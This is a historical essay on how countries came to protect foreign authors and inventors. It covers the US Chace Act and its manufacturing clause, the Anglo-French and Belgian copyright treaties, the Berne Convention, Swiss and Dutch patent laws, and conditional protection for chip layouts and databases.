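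Munro and his fellow reprinters denied that they were pirates, since anyone could lawfully reprint a foreign book, and argued that courtesy was a cartel that kept prices high. Holt replied that any publisher who behaved himself was welcome to join, though this was easier for a firm that already published Hardy. Holt had been paying Hardy a 10% royalty on American sales, but the cheap editions made it unprofitable to go on publishing him. Appleton found it hard to keep paying the novelist Rhoda Broughton $1,000 a book. The Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal antitrust law, put courtesy at further risk by making agreements not to compete illegal, although nobody ever prosecuted the publishers for it.

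A copyright law, which had once threatened the established publishers' arrangements, now offered them an exclusive right that even Munro would have to respect. By 1884 the Harpers were discussing the terms they would want in such a law, above all that protected foreign books be printed in the United States. In the same year, authors and their supporters founded the American Copyright League and campaigned for the law, presenting it as a matter of national honour and public benefit. Henry Charles Lea, who drafted the successful bill, was a nephew of Henry Carey, one of the best-known opponents of international copyright.

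The remaining objection came from typesetters, who feared that once a British publisher owned the American copyright in a novel, it would typeset and print the book in Britain and ship the copies over. Their unions insisted on a rule to prevent this, and the bill's supporters accepted it.

### The bargain of 1891

The Chace Act, which took effect on 1 July 1891, protected foreigners whose own countries either treated Americans equally or belonged to an open reciprocal agreement. Its *manufacturing clause*, as it became known, denied American copyright to any book, by a foreigner or an American, unless the type had been set in the United States. In practice, the book also had to be published there no later than anywhere else.

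Britain passed the reciprocity test easily. In June the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, sent the American legation a description of existing copyright law in British territories. On 2 July the American minister in London, Robert Lincoln, replied in *Mr. Lincoln to Lord Salisbury* that the president had found this sufficient the day before. Other countries followed one at a time. President Cleveland added Portugal in 1893 with *Proclamation 359*, then Mexico and Chile in 1896 with *Proclamation 383* and *Proclamation 386*. The proclamations certify that each country qualified, but they do not show whether any of them had changed its law to do so.

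The manufacturing clause was a much bigger obstacle. A British novelist needed an American publisher willing to typeset the book and publish it at the same time as the London edition. Famous authors could arrange this, but an unknown one often had to succeed in Britain before an American publisher took interest, and by then it was too late to claim copyright. French novelists were formally eligible from the first day, but they had to have the French text set by American typesetters before the book came out in Paris. Quarrels between British and American writers and publishers therefore continued long after the act, which was meant to end them.

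The nationality rule could also defeat a claim by someone whose own country qualified. In *Bong v. Campbell* (1909), a German publisher had bought the rights to a painting by a Peruvian artist and sued an American company for copying it. Germans qualified for American copyright, but no president had issued a proclamation for Peru. The U.S. Supreme Court decided that the artist had no American copyright to sell, so the publisher had not acquired one.

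### Why Congress acted when it did

Foreign pressure does little to explain why Congress acted in 1891. Britain had been offering an exchange of rights since 1838, and its courts had withdrawn protection from most American authors in 1854, but Congress did not act in response to either. In his 1891 note, Salisbury described existing law and offered no new concession.

The explanation that American authors wanted rights abroad is stronger. Barnes treats the act as recognition that American literature had come of age, which is close to Khan's view. But Prescott and Cooper were already earning large sums in Britain before 1854, so the wish was old. By the 1880s more authors probably shared it, and they now had an organisation. Letters and petitions can prove that authors asked for foreign rights, but not that expected earnings abroad had grown larger than the savings from free reprinting, which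 is when the importer in the model changes its policy.

The collapse of courtesy fits the dates best, because it turned the most powerful opponents of copyright into supporters in the decade or so before the act. However, many of the publishers' accounts of ruinous competition before 1891 come from a government inquiry published in 1901, when the publishers had reason to praise a law that suited them. Spoo leaves open whether free reprinting threatened the supply of foreign books or whether the publishers were defending a comfortable monopoly. The 1901 inquiry failed to establish whether the act had raised book prices, partly because its questions grouped courtesy editions with pirated ones.

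Moral argument alone cannot explain the timing of the act, since reformers had called reprinting theft since the 1830s. Wilf gives the American Copyright League's public campaign much of the credit for the act, but thinks the campaign turned into bargaining among interest groups. The act's text supports him. The reformers' moral objection to reprinting applied wherever the type was set, yet they accepted a law that let reprinting continue against any author who could not meet the printers' terms on American typesetting. They evidently thought the printers' support, or at least their silence, was worth that concession. No archive can establish whether the bill could have passed without the printers' support or silence.

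### Ninety-five years of the manufacturing clause

Congress never went back to general free reprinting. The principle of the 1891 act by then benefited American publishers with contracts to protect, and no foreign government had to keep up a threat to preserve it. Printers had gained from the act too, and they held on to their part of the bargain just as firmly. The copyright act of 1909 required books to be printed and bound, as well as typeset, in the United States, although it exempted foreign books in foreign languages. It also gave foreign countries another way to qualify, by offering Americans protection "substantially equal" to what American law offered their own authors. The text is in the Coolidge Foundation's *Proclamation, December 27, 1923* (1923).

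Books in English by foreigners still often lacked American copyright, and a form of courtesy survived for them. American editions of James Joyce's *Ulysses* in 1934 and J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* in 1965 carried statements by their authors supporting the authorised publisher, because neither book had a secure American copyright.

The United States exempted foreign authors from the clause only when it wanted something from other countries. In 1954 it decided to join the Universal Copyright Convention, which forbade it to impose the clause on authors from other member states. The printing unions opposed the change, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Open Executive Session to Consider the Nomination of Dorcas Hardy*, a record that includes a history of the clause. The clause had been introduced in exchange for protecting foreign authors, but it now applied mainly to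 Americans, who could lose their copyright by having their books printed abroad.

In 1976 Congress set the clause to expire on 1 July 1982, but in 1982 it voted for a four-year extension. President Reagan vetoed the extension, and Congress overrode him by 324 votes to 86 in the House and 84 to 9 in the Senate. The country was in a deep recession, and the Labor Department had estimated that ending the clause could cost up to 367,000 jobs. *Deregulating Book Imports* (Boyd 1991) describes what happened next from the viewpoint of a Commerce Department official on the winning side.

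The European Community complained under the GATT. The United States relied on an exception for trade laws older than the GATT, but the panel found that it did not apply, according to the WTO's summary of the case. The United States could have blocked the ruling but did not, and the GATT Council adopted it in May 1984 (Raghavan, 1984, *GATT Council Adopts Panel Rulings Against U.S.A. and Japan*). The Community now had a legal basis for retaliating if Congress extended the clause again.

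It announced its targets in early 1986. *Renewing the Manufacturing Clause Means More Trouble for U.S. Exports*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that opposed the clause, valued the goods at $300 million to $500 million a year. They included tobacco, paper, chemicals and textile machinery, none of which had anything to do with where Americans printed their books. Eleven firms and trade associations from the threatened industries joined a coalition against the clause, and many were among the coalition's most active members.

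The printers had meanwhile written a bill to make the clause permanent, with exemptions for countries that met strict standards on copyright, workers' rights and trade in printed goods. They presented it as a bargaining chip that would encourage other countries to protect American work. Boyd thought that few countries could have met the standards, so he saw the reciprocity as a cover for the trade barrier. The clause also backfired with Singapore, where copying of American works was widespread. Singapore announced that it would not rewrite its copyright law while the clause still applied to it. That alarmed American computer companies, which wanted protection for their software abroad, and 17 computer manufacturers and associations joined the coalition.

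The bill had 22 senators and more than 130 House members as sponsors, but in June a House subcommittee approved it by only 7 votes to 6. The Senate Finance Committee then restored the original end date. Neither chamber voted on the bill, and the clause expired on 1 July 1986.

This is much better evidence that retaliation works than anything in the run-up to 1891. Congress had kept the same clause over a presidential veto four years earlier, before Europe won its case. The threat also worked as a political reading of the model suggests, by giving exporters who had never cared about book printing a reason to lobby against the printers. But other things had also changed since 1982. Unemployment had fallen from more than 9% to 7%, newer government studies had found that few jobs were at risk, and Reagan's trade officials, who had been almost silent before, campaigned against the clause. Its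 opponents also had an easier task than reformers usually do, because they only had to stop Congress from acting.

The end of the clause removed one obstacle to joining the Berne Convention, which bars members from making a foreign author's copyright depend on formalities such as local printing. Another obstacle was the copyright notice that American law had long required in published books. Congress made the notice optional in 1988, and the United States joined the following year. By then, American film, record and software companies were asking foreign governments for the protection that British novelists had once wanted from Congress.

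## Case history: Britain, France and the treaties that led to the Berne Convention

While Congress was rejecting Henry Clay's copyright bills, Britain and France were trying to get their books protected on the Continent. They tried three methods in under fifteen years. Britain's act of 1838 offered copyright to foreign authors whose countries gave British authors the same. When no country accepted, Britain added lower import duties on books to the offer. In March 1852, France protected all foreign works without asking for anything in return. Some governments received more than one of these offers, so their responses give some idea of which method worked.

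### The offer that nobody accepted

In the 1830s Paris publishers sold English books at between a sixth and half of the London price. In 1831 Baudry and Galignani began a joint series of British authors that ran to nearly 450 titles by 1850, and copies turned up in bookshops all over England. Deazley's *Commentary on International Copyright Act 1838* (2008) repeats a story that Wordsworth went into a shop in Piccadilly without giving his name and asked for the Galignani edition of his own poems. He raised his order in stages to 500 copies, and the bookseller said he could supply them if given time.

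British law already banned importing foreign reprints of British books for sale, but it could not stop a Paris firm from selling them to the rest of Europe. The International Copyright Act 1838 let the Crown protect books first published in a foreign country if that country protected British books in return. The Crown could withdraw the protection later.

Members of Parliament saw the weakness of the offer as soon as Charles Poulett Thomson, president of the Board of Trade, proposed it. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a Mr Milnes warned that Britain would be "greatly the gainers", because the French read far more English books than the British read French ones. He doubted that a French government would defy the Paris book trade for such a bargain. Lord Mahon gave Switzerland as an extreme case. Nobody in Britain published Swiss books, so Britain had no copying to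 give up in exchange, and any piracy a treaty drove out of Paris and Brussels could move to Geneva.

Lord John Russell, the home secretary, replied that Britain could not negotiate until it had something to give. He also saw that a treaty would help France in a way Milnes had missed, by shutting out the copies of French books that Brussels printers were selling in Britain. Thomson admitted that if the difficulties proved too great, his bill would become "a dead letter".

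In March 1839 the British Foreign Office told its diplomats to propose copyright treaties to other governments, including those of France, Prussia and the United States. France never replied officially. The American minister in London promised to ask Washington, and the Foreign Office heard nothing more. Prussia negotiated but broke off the talks in 1840.

France's silence fits Milnes's prediction, but Prussia gave a different reason. British copyright lasted 28 years from publication or until the author's death, whichever was later, while Prussia protected a book until 30 years after the author's death. The act also left British publishers free to translate foreign books without permission, and most British readers could read German books only in translation. The Prussian government called this "only an apparent reciprocity".

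Prussia had passed a law in 1837 offering copyright to foreign authors whose countries did the same for Prussians. Two governments that both wanted reciprocity failed to agree because they could not settle what counted as an equal exchange. Keohane later attributed this difficulty to specific reciprocity in general.

Foreigners could also get British protection by publishing in Britain first. In 1835 an English court upheld the copyright in an opera by the French composer Auber because the music had come out in London before it came out in France. A foreign author who could arrange this had less need of a treaty. The 1838 act cast doubt on the ruling, but the House of Lords did not settle the matter until 1854.

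### Lower duties for countries that signed

Britain then improved its offer in several ways. An act of 1842 lengthened copyright to 42 years from publication, or seven years after the author's death if that was later. The International Copyright Act 1844 extended the offer beyond books to works of art and the performance of plays and music. Another act that year let the Crown reduce import duties on books and engravings from countries that signed a copyright treaty. Prussia had also complained about these duties, because the German states taxed imported books much more lightly than Britain did.

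Prussia signed in 1846, and other German states followed. The table lists the dates of the German treaties up to 1847, taken from Deazley's *Commentary on International Copyright Act 1844* (2008), and the dates for the next three partners.

| Partner | Convention signed |
|---|---|
| Prussia | 13 May 1846 |
| Saxony | August 1846 |
| Brunswick | March 1847 |
| Thuringian Union | July 1847 |
| Hanover | August 1847 |
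| Oldenburg | December 1847 |
| France | 3 November 1851 |
| Hamburg | 16 August 1853 |
| Belgium | 12 August 1854 |

The German treaties cannot show how much the lower duties mattered, because Britain had met Prussia's other complaints at about the same time. France is a better test. Britain could offer it lower duties from 1844, but the talks failed because France also wanted its authors to control translations, which British ministers thought excessive. Deazley's *Commentary on International Copyright Act 1852* (2008) shows that the two sides agreed only when Britain conceded a translation right lasting five years. Lower duties may have helped persuade France to sign, but they were not enough on their own.

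The *Convention between Her Majesty and the French Republic*, as printed in the London Gazette, ties copyright to tariffs. It opens with both governments' wish to extend copyright, then records Queen Victoria's consent to lower the duties on French books, prints and music. Article I grants national treatment, meaning that authors from each country have the same copyright in the other, for the same length of time, as they would if they had published there.

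An act of 1846 allowed the Queen to reduce the duty on imported books only for a country whose authors she had already granted copyright. Her order of 10 January 1852, printed in The London Gazette, therefore first states that she has granted copyright to works published in France, then sets the new rates. On 17 January the duty on books in French fell from 50 shillings a hundredweight (about 51 kilograms) to 15. The duty on French editions of British books fell by half to 50 shillings, which left British printers some protection against cheaper French printing.

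Britain was slower to keep its side of these bargains. The act of 1844 offered foreigners protection for "other Works of Art", but Deazley's *Commentary on Fine Arts Copyright Act 1862* (2008) points out that British law gave no copyright in paintings or drawings until 1862. The translation right that France had fought for was also hard to use. An author had to reserve it in print, register the book in London and deposit a copy within three months, and publish at least part of a translation within a year of registration. Within two months of the act that introduced these rules, a British trade paper noted with regret that very few people were using them.

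Even authors who tried to comply could lose protection. The French writers of the play *Frou-Frou* registered it in London in 1869 and sold the British rights for £80. Their buyer published an English version that moved the story to England and gave it English characters. When a Brighton theatre staged a rival translation, the judge held in *Wood v. Chart* (1870) that the authorised version was an adaptation rather than a translation, so the buyer had no right to enforce. By the test for durability, Britain had formally adopted the rule but lagged well behind in practice.

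### How Belgium stopped reprinting French books

Belgian printers had been free to copy foreign books since 1814, when the new government of the Netherlands, which then included Belgium, opened the trade to every printer. A law of 1817 protected a foreign book only if it was printed in the kingdom or brought out with a local publisher, a condition much like the one Congress imposed in 1891. The trade in copies, almost all of French books, flourished in the 1830s and 1840s, and Brussels printers even reprinted whole Paris reviews.

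The Belgian reprint trade was declining before any treaty affected it, and the decline had already begun when a critic denounced the trade in 1844. Belgian printers had weakened one another by competing, French publishers had cut their prices, and some authors had made private arrangements with the reprinters.

France nevertheless kept asking for a treaty. In a memorandum to parliament (Chambre des Représentants, *Convention pour la garantie réciproque de la propriété artistique et littéraire*, 1854), the Belgian government said that France had raised copyright in all their earlier negotiations, with varying insistence. The two countries signed a copyright convention and a trade convention on 22 August 1852. Belgium did not put the copyright convention into effect until the spring of 1854, after further agreements with France.

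The Anglo-French convention put a different kind of pressure on Belgium. In 1853 Belgium exported books worth about 2.4 million francs, including 1.29 million to Britain, some of which went on to America. French publishers now paid a much lower British duty than their Belgian rivals. P. J. Hanicq, a printer in Mechelen who sold Latin books in England, wrote to his government that he could not keep up with a powerful group of competing booksellers unless Belgium got the French rate, but he did not mention authors' rights.

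The Belgian government asked for the same rate, and Britain refused unless Belgium protected British authors. Chambre des Représentants prints the government's account of these talks and the convention that ended them in August 1854. Under Article X, Britain would charge a duty of 15 shillings on Belgian books while the convention lasted, and would extend to Belgium any lower rate it gave another country. The convention ran for ten years and then from year to year, and either side could leave at a year's notice. If Belgium left, it would lose both the promised rate and copyright protection.

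Britain gave a discount to Belgium's competitor and let Belgian publishers ask for the same, so it did not need to threaten Belgium. The discount affected Belgian exporters much as a penalty would have, but without the public accusation that makes it embarrassing for a government to give in.

But Belgium also had little left to protect. Its foreign minister told parliament that Belgians had by then entirely stopped reprinting English books, so the treaty would take no work away from the industry. He had reason to play down the harm because he was asking parliament to approve the treaty, but the earlier decline of the reprint trade supports him. He also argued, more convincingly, that Belgium had already accepted the principle in its treaty with France, so holding out against Britain no longer served any purpose.

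After almost seven years of the French convention, the Belgian government extended it and reported that nobody could now question its principle. Chambre des Représentants records that a bill then before parliament would have given foreigners the same rights as Belgians. The lower duties may have brought Belgium's change of policy forward by some years, but they probably did not end the trade on their own, because competition was already destroying it.

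### The French decree of 1852

On 28 March 1852 Louis-Napoléon, the president of France, made it an offence to copy foreign works in France, or to sell or export the copies. The decree applied whatever the author's nationality, even if the author's own country did not protect French authors. Foreign authors could sue on the same conditions as French ones. Jacques-Pierre Abbatucci, the justice minister, argued that because foreigners could own land and goods in France, they should also be able to own the rights to their books there. IPRMENTLAW's *A French Kiss for International Copyright*, an article on a legal blog, translates the decree and quotes later French jurists on it.

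One of those jurists, Alcide Darras, wrote in 1887 that everything changed after the decree. Between 1841 and 1852, France had bargained over tariffs like any trading nation and obtained only four copyright conventions. By 1865 it had 57. Darras thought France could then negotiate as the "sovereign of a moral empire". Lucien Bastide, writing in 1890, counted 20 agreements between 1852 and 1857.

A French writer argued for this method in 1839, as Britain was making its unsuccessful offers. He thought that strict reciprocity would attract only the states that stood to gain from it, while a generous example might move even those that profited from copying. He was right about the British offers. The increase in French conventions, from about one every three years to about four a year, appears to support the other half of his argument.

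The timing is less clear than the totals make it look. At least two of Darras's four early conventions, those with Portugal and Britain, date from 1851, so the pace was already rising before the decree. The totals also count a treaty with a tiny state the same as one with a great power. Germany was not yet unified, and France signed with many of the small German states, as Britain had done in 1846 and 1847.

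France also kept bargaining over trade. It signed its Belgian copyright convention on the same day as a trade convention, less than five months after the decree. It did the same with Prussia on 2 August 1862 and with Switzerland on 30 June 1864. Lord Mahon had said that Britain could not bargain with Switzerland because Britain had no Swiss books to stop copying, but France could offer Swiss goods access to its market. From 1860, when France and Britain agreed to cut tariffs, French negotiators made trade treaties all over Europe, often alongside copyright agreements.

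These trade treaties cannot explain the whole increase, because Bastide's 20 agreements came before most of them. If he and Darras counted the same way, the pace was about four agreements a year up to 1857 and only slightly higher after that. The decree may have made it easier for small states to sign, and having a ready-made text helped. Belgium, for instance, modelled its own convention on the one between France and Prussia.

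Even after the decree, France could offer more secure protection in treaty negotiations. The Belgian convention, as reprinted in unionisme.be's *Convention pour la garantie réciproque de la propriété littéraire et artistique*, lists among France's aims that Belgians should keep the protection the decree had given them. Louis-Napoléon could have revoked that protection by another decree, and a treaty made it secure.

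France also gave up little by issuing the decree. The most valuable foreign books for Paris reprinters were English, and the convention with Britain had covered new ones since January. France exported many books to the rest of Europe, so it had more to gain from a general ban on copying than almost any other country. Belgium would have lost much more by setting the same example of unconditional protection.

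Bastide also objected that the decree "innovated nothing". In his view the revolutionary laws of 1791 and 1793 had protected authors without regard to nationality, and the decree confirmed a right that foreigners had held for more than half a century. Darras agreed about the old laws but thought that French courts had misread them. Abbatucci wrote in his report that foreigners could not prevent the copying of their works in France, which supports Darras's view of what the courts did. Foreign governments would have judged France by its courts, so the decree could have impressed them even if Bastide was right about the law. Bastide and Darras both believed that copyright was a natural right that began with the act of creation, which gave them a reason to prefer an account in which principle succeeded where bargaining had failed.

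### The union of 1886

By the 1880s a European author's rights depended on dozens of separate conventions, each with its own dates and formalities. Authors and publishers wanted a single treaty. In 1878 the novelist Victor Hugo became president of a new International Literary Association in Paris. At its congress in Rome in 1882, Paul Schmidt of the German publishers' guild proposed a union like the existing international postal union. The association drafted ten articles at Berne in 1883, and the Swiss government invited other states to three diplomatic conferences there.

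Britain hesitated to sign the Berne Convention. Deazley's *Commentary on International Copyright Act 1886* (2008) quotes Thomas Farrer, the senior official at the Board of Trade, who thought the American market was worth more to British authors than all of Europe. He did not want Britain to sign anything the United States might dislike. In 1885 publishers and authors urged the Foreign Office to sign, warning that if other countries formed a union and cancelled their old treaties with Britain, English books would have no copyright outside the British Empire.

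Deazley thinks this argument helped to persuade Lord Salisbury, then both prime minister and foreign secretary, to let the British delegates vote. No government had threatened Britain, but the prospect of being left out influenced it much as the lower French duty had influenced Belgium. That prospect mattered because Britain sold many books abroad. A country that exported few would have had little to lose by staying out.

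Ten states signed the Berne Convention on 9 September 1886: Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Haiti, Italy, Liberia, Spain, Switzerland and Tunisia. All but Liberia ratified it before it took effect in December 1887. The United States had sent only an observer. The union then had about 500 million inhabitants, some 300 million of them in the British Empire.

The Berne Convention's main rule is national treatment, set out in Article II of the English text that The London Gazette printed in 1887. An author has to complete only the formalities of the country where the work was first published. This removed the requirements to register in London and deposit copies with a library, which had kept many foreign authors from getting protection under the treaty of 1851.

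National treatment alone would have revived Prussia's complaint of 1840, because a country with a long copyright term would have protected foreign books for longer than countries with shorter terms protected its own. The drafters therefore limited a foreign book's protection to the term in its country of origin, so that any two countries would protect each other's books for the shorter of their two terms. If country A protects books for 50 years after the author's death and country B for 30, a book from B gets 30 years in A because its home term is 30, and a book from A gets 30 years in B because B gives no book more than that.

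This was exact reciprocity in the length of protection, but the drafters did not otherwise try to equalise the value of what members exchanged. If B's readers bought ten times as many books from A as A's readers bought from B, B still paid ten times as much and could not claim compensation or withhold protection on that ground. A member could also no longer drop one partner while keeping the others, as Britain could have done under its separate conventions.

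The convention set few minimum rules. For ten years from publication, only authors could translate their works or allow others to do so. Newspapers could reprint articles from other member countries unless the author or publisher had forbidden it, and nobody could forbid the reprinting of political discussion or news of the day. Each country decided how much a schoolbook could quote. The convention set no minimum length of copyright until later revisions.

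British delegates were largely responsible for the treaty leaving so much to national law. Whenever the conference could not agree on a common rule, they proposed that each country keep its own. This made the treaty easy to join but weak, though its members could strengthen it later. They extended the translation right at their first revision conference, in Paris in 1896.

The convention also benefited outsiders. Article III protected a publisher in a member country throughout the union, even for a book by an author whose country had not joined. To deal with this gap, the members added the power to retaliate in 1914.

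The large countries that signed the Berne Convention had mostly accepted the principle of protecting foreign works years before, in bargains over tariffs or translations. Britain already had copyright conventions with Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and France had a wider network of them. Berne put those bargains into a common and more lasting form. The Netherlands, which published many translations of foreign books, stayed out until 1912.

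### Patents in Switzerland and the Netherlands

Patents followed a similar course, except that the Paris Convention of 1883, which gave inventors national treatment, did not require members to have a patent law. The Netherlands and Switzerland both signed it without one. The Netherlands had abolished its law in 1869, when free traders in parliament regarded patents as an unjustified monopoly, and Switzerland had never had a working national one. Dutch and Swiss inventors could then obtain patents in France on the same terms as the French, even though French inventors could obtain none in the Netherlands or Switzerland.

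Dutch manufacturers used this freedom. Philips, for example, started making electric light bulbs in Eindhoven in 1891 without paying for foreign patents. Other members of the Paris union criticised the Dutch for taking without giving, but the Netherlands was slow to respond. It passed a new patent law in 1910 and began to grant patents in 1912, 43 years after it had abolished them. By then it had manufacturers with inventions of their own to protect, so Khan's explanation accounts for its return to patents at least as well as foreign pressure does.

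In Switzerland, watchmakers and machine builders wanted patents, but the chemical industry did not. Swiss voters refused to give the federal government power over patents in 1866 and 1882, but agreed in 1887. The 1888 law covered only inventions that a model could represent, such as watch mechanisms. It excluded processes for making dye, so the dye makers of Basel could go on using processes that German companies had patented in Germany.

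Germany was both the chief victim of this copying and a large customer for Swiss goods. In the two countries' 1904 trade treaty, Germany reserved the right to raise its duties on Swiss coal-tar dyes unless Switzerland protected chemical processes by the end of 1907. Swiss voters approved the necessary constitutional change in 1905. Parliament passed the new law in June 1907, and it took effect on 1 December, a month before the deadline.

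The dates make this a much clearer case of a successful threat than anything in the history of the Berne Convention. Germany specified the law it wanted, the deadline and the penalty. It aimed the penalty at the industry doing the copying, so the Basel firms had to weigh free use of German processes against their sales in Germany. The European Community could not target its threat this way in 1986, when it had to threaten trade in tobacco and textile machinery to influence a law about printing.

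The threat also came at a favourable time. By 1904 the Basel companies had their own laboratories and held patents abroad, so they had more to gain from patents at home than in 1888, when the same demand might have met more resistance. Switzerland gave Germany what it had asked for and little more. The new law covered processes for making chemicals but not the chemicals themselves, which Switzerland did not make patentable until 1978. Germany had no grounds to complain, because its own law had the same exclusion until 1968.

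## Laws that protect foreigners only if their country does the same: chip designs and databases

Germany's threat to Swiss dye makers put pressure on one country, but in 1984 the US Congress put pressure on every country at once. It created a new right for chip designs and withheld it from foreigners unless their governments moved towards a similar law. The EU did the same for databases in 1996. Each law offered every foreign government the same terms, so the different responses help show when such offers work.

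### A new right for chip layouts

A semiconductor chip has many patterned layers, which manufacturers at that time formed using photographic stencils called masks. Designing a full set of masks could take years and cost millions of dollars. A rival could buy the finished chip, photograph each layer and make its own masks for a fraction of the cost. Neither patent nor copyright law was well suited to preventing this kind of copying.

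The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of November 1984 gave the owner of an original layout ten years of control over copying it, if they registered it within two years of first selling the chip. Competitors could still take a chip apart to learn from it and design their own. The computer maker Digital Equipment timed the launch of an important set of chips so that the act would cover them, according to *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987), the record of a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on how the act was working.

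Foreign owners could qualify under a treaty, but no suitable treaty existed. They could also qualify if the president proclaimed that their country protected Americans either as it protected its own citizens or on much the same basis as American law. The first of these tests resembled the one in the copyright act of 1891, so the law was looser on paper than material reciprocity. In practice, American officials looked closely at the content of foreign laws. Donald Quigg, the commissioner of patents, told the senators that a compatible law had to last at least ten years, allow reverse engineering to about the same extent as the American act, and permit compulsory licences only in narrow circumstances. (A compulsory licence lets someone use protected work without the owner's consent, usually for a fee.)

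Passing a law takes time, so Congress added a temporary route. Under section 914 of title 17 of the U.S. Code, the secretary of commerce could issue an *interim order* that protected a country's chip layouts before it had a law of its own. Three conditions applied:

- The government had to be making good-faith efforts and reasonable progress towards a similar law or a treaty.
- The country's companies could not be copying protected layouts or selling the copies.
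- The order had to promote the purposes of the act and international cooperation on chip protection.

The patent office published each request and invited comments on it, and could hold a hearing. It could also withdraw an order if the country stopped making progress. The power to issue orders was due to expire on 8 November 1987.

### How quickly other countries followed

By February 1987, interim orders covered sixteen countries: Japan, Sweden, Canada, Australia and the twelve members of the European Community, the EU's predecessor. The table compares the orders with the dates when governments adopted chip laws.

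| Country or bloc | Interim order by February 1987 | Chip law adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | May 1985 |
| Sweden | Yes | December 1986 |
| European Community | Yes | Directive in December 1986, most large members' laws in late 1987 |
| Australia | Yes | 1989 |
| Canada | Yes | 1990 |
| Switzerland | Under review | 1992 |
| South Korea | No | 1992 |
| Taiwan | No | 1995 |
| India | No | 2000 |
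| Brazil | No | 2007 |

Japan acted within seven months of the American law. The European directive required members to have their laws in force by 7 November 1987, one day before the American power was due to expire. Europe probably chose that date in response to the American deadline. West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Britain all met the directive's deadline.

Quigg told the senators that protection in the world's largest chip market had been "a real incentive". Ronald Reiling, who testified for the American chip industry, said the offer had "proven irresistible to a number of key market countries". Both wanted Congress to renew the power to issue orders, so they had reason to praise it, but the dates support their claims.

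The timing is weaker evidence about why Japan wanted a law. Japanese companies were taking the lead in the world chip market and had many designs to protect. They obtained 481 of the 1,263 American registrations issued in 1985, while British companies, the next largest foreign group, obtained 39. Khan's explanation, that countries protect foreign work once they have valuable work of their own, also fits Japan. The American offer probably determined when Japan passed its law and much of what was in it, but Japanese chipmakers might have asked for a similar law within a few years without it.

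Australia and Canada were slower, though both did finish. The interim orders may have contributed to the delay, because their companies already had American protection and Congress kept extending the deadline, which gave the two governments less reason to finish. The U.S. Congress's *Semiconductor International Protection Extension Act of 1991* (1991) extended the power again after Congress found that most industrialised countries qualified for orders.

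Foreign companies also had ways around the condition. They could sell a chip in the United States before anywhere else, or transfer the American rights to an American owner. The US Copyright Office had tried to require a transfer of worldwide rights, because it feared that letting companies transfer only the American rights would make foreign governments less eager to seek orders. It gave up after receiving three written comments against the idea and none in favor.

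### The treaty that never took effect

The United States hoped to replace the interim orders with a treaty. Ralph Oman, the register of copyrights, led the American delegation to the preparatory talks and told senators in 1987 that India and Brazil were among the hardest countries to persuade. Both hoped to build chip industries, and neither yet had many designs that others would copy. Several developing countries wanted broad compulsory licences, which the United States refused to accept.

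Delegates adopted a treaty on chip designs in Washington in 1989, as Filewrapper's *Integrated Circuit Layout Design Protection Series* (2023) recounts. The United States and Japan, the two largest chip producers, voted against it. They objected to its licensing rules, its minimum term of eight years and its lenient treatment of companies that unknowingly sold products containing copied chips. The treaty needed five ratifications to take effect and never got them.

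Most of the treaty's rules survived because TRIPS included them by reference in 1994, after negotiators had changed the parts that the United States and Japan disliked. They set the minimum term at ten years, dropped the treaty's licensing rule, and required innocent sellers to pay a reasonable royalty once they learned that the chips were copies. India and Brazil adopted chip laws only after accepting TRIPS, which tied these rules to trade. Conditional protection had not persuaded them to do so in the 1980s, when they had little to gain from protection in America. By 2000, however, Indian engineers were designing many chips for foreign companies, so India's law may also reflect its own industry's interests.

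The right turned out to matter little. Hsieh (2018), in *A Bridge Between Copyright and Patent Law*, asked why companies so seldom use the American act. One likely reason is that chips gained more layers and came to depend on their factory's exact process, so photographing a rival's chip no longer produced a usable copy. Governments that passed chip laws therefore gave up less than a country that stopped reprinting foreign novels or making unlicensed drugs, and their quick response may show only that conditional offers can win small concessions.

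### The European database right

The EU's Database Directive of March 1996 created a right for anyone who had invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents of a database, even if the contents were plain facts. For 15 years, the maker could stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the database. A substantial new investment started another 15 years, so a regularly updated database could stay protected indefinitely.

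The EU's database right covered only EU nationals, EU residents, and companies formed and based in the EU. Other database makers could get it only through an agreement concluded by the EU's Council of Ministers, and the directive's preamble reserved such agreements for countries with comparable protection. A similar law was therefore not enough without an agreement. When Britain left the EU, it kept its own version of the right, but no agreement covered British databases made from 2021 onwards, so they did not have the right in the EU. Britain now likewise withholds its right from new EU databases.

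The main target of the condition was the United States, which produced about twice as many databases as Europe in 1996. American publishers had their own reason to want a new right. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court had allowed a company to copy names and numbers from another company's telephone directory. Copyright requires originality, and the Court found none in an alphabetical list of subscribers. Members of Congress proposed several database bills between 1996 and 2004, and the House of Representatives passed one in 1998. Supporters, including the publisher Reed Elsevier, argued that without such a law, Europeans could copy American databases freely.

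None of the bills became law. Scientists and librarians feared that companies would gain control over facts, and internet companies that collected other people's data feared lawsuits. The Justice Department also doubted that the Constitution allowed Congress to protect what the Supreme Court had just left free. The chip industry had worked with Congress for eight years on the chip act, which faced no comparable opposition at home by the time it passed. Delegates to a WIPO conference in December 1996 also shelved a proposed database treaty.

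The European threat was also easy to avoid. An American publisher with a genuine European subsidiary could have that subsidiary make the database and own the right, and the largest publishers already had offices in Europe. Others could rely on passwords and contracts. Smaller firms with no European base were the most exposed to copying in Europe, and they also had less influence in Congress.

The European Commission then found little evidence that the right worked even for Europeans. In its first evaluation, in December 2005, it described the economic effect as unproven. The number of European databases in a standard industry directory rose to 4,085 in 2001 but fell to 3,095 in 2004, almost the same as in 1998. Meanwhile, American producers, who had no such right, increased their lead to about three to one. European publishers told the Commission that the right was important to them, and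 it stayed in force. A second evaluation in 2018 again found no proof that it had stimulated investment. The directory counts cannot show how many databases Europe would have produced without the directive, and a huge legal archive and a small list each count as one entry. Even so, the counts gave American opponents of a database right a strong argument against copying Europe.

### Why one offer worked and the other did not

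| | Chip layouts | Databases |
|---|---|---|
| **Producing countries** | A few, led by the United States and Japan | Many, with the United States far ahead |
| **Size of the affected industry** | Large, and essential to all electronics | Smaller, and spread across publishing, law, finance and science |
| **Demand for the right in the target country** | Strong among chipmakers | Divided, with organised opposition |
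| **Cost of staying out** | Rivals could copy its chips in the largest market | Small for companies with a European subsidiary |

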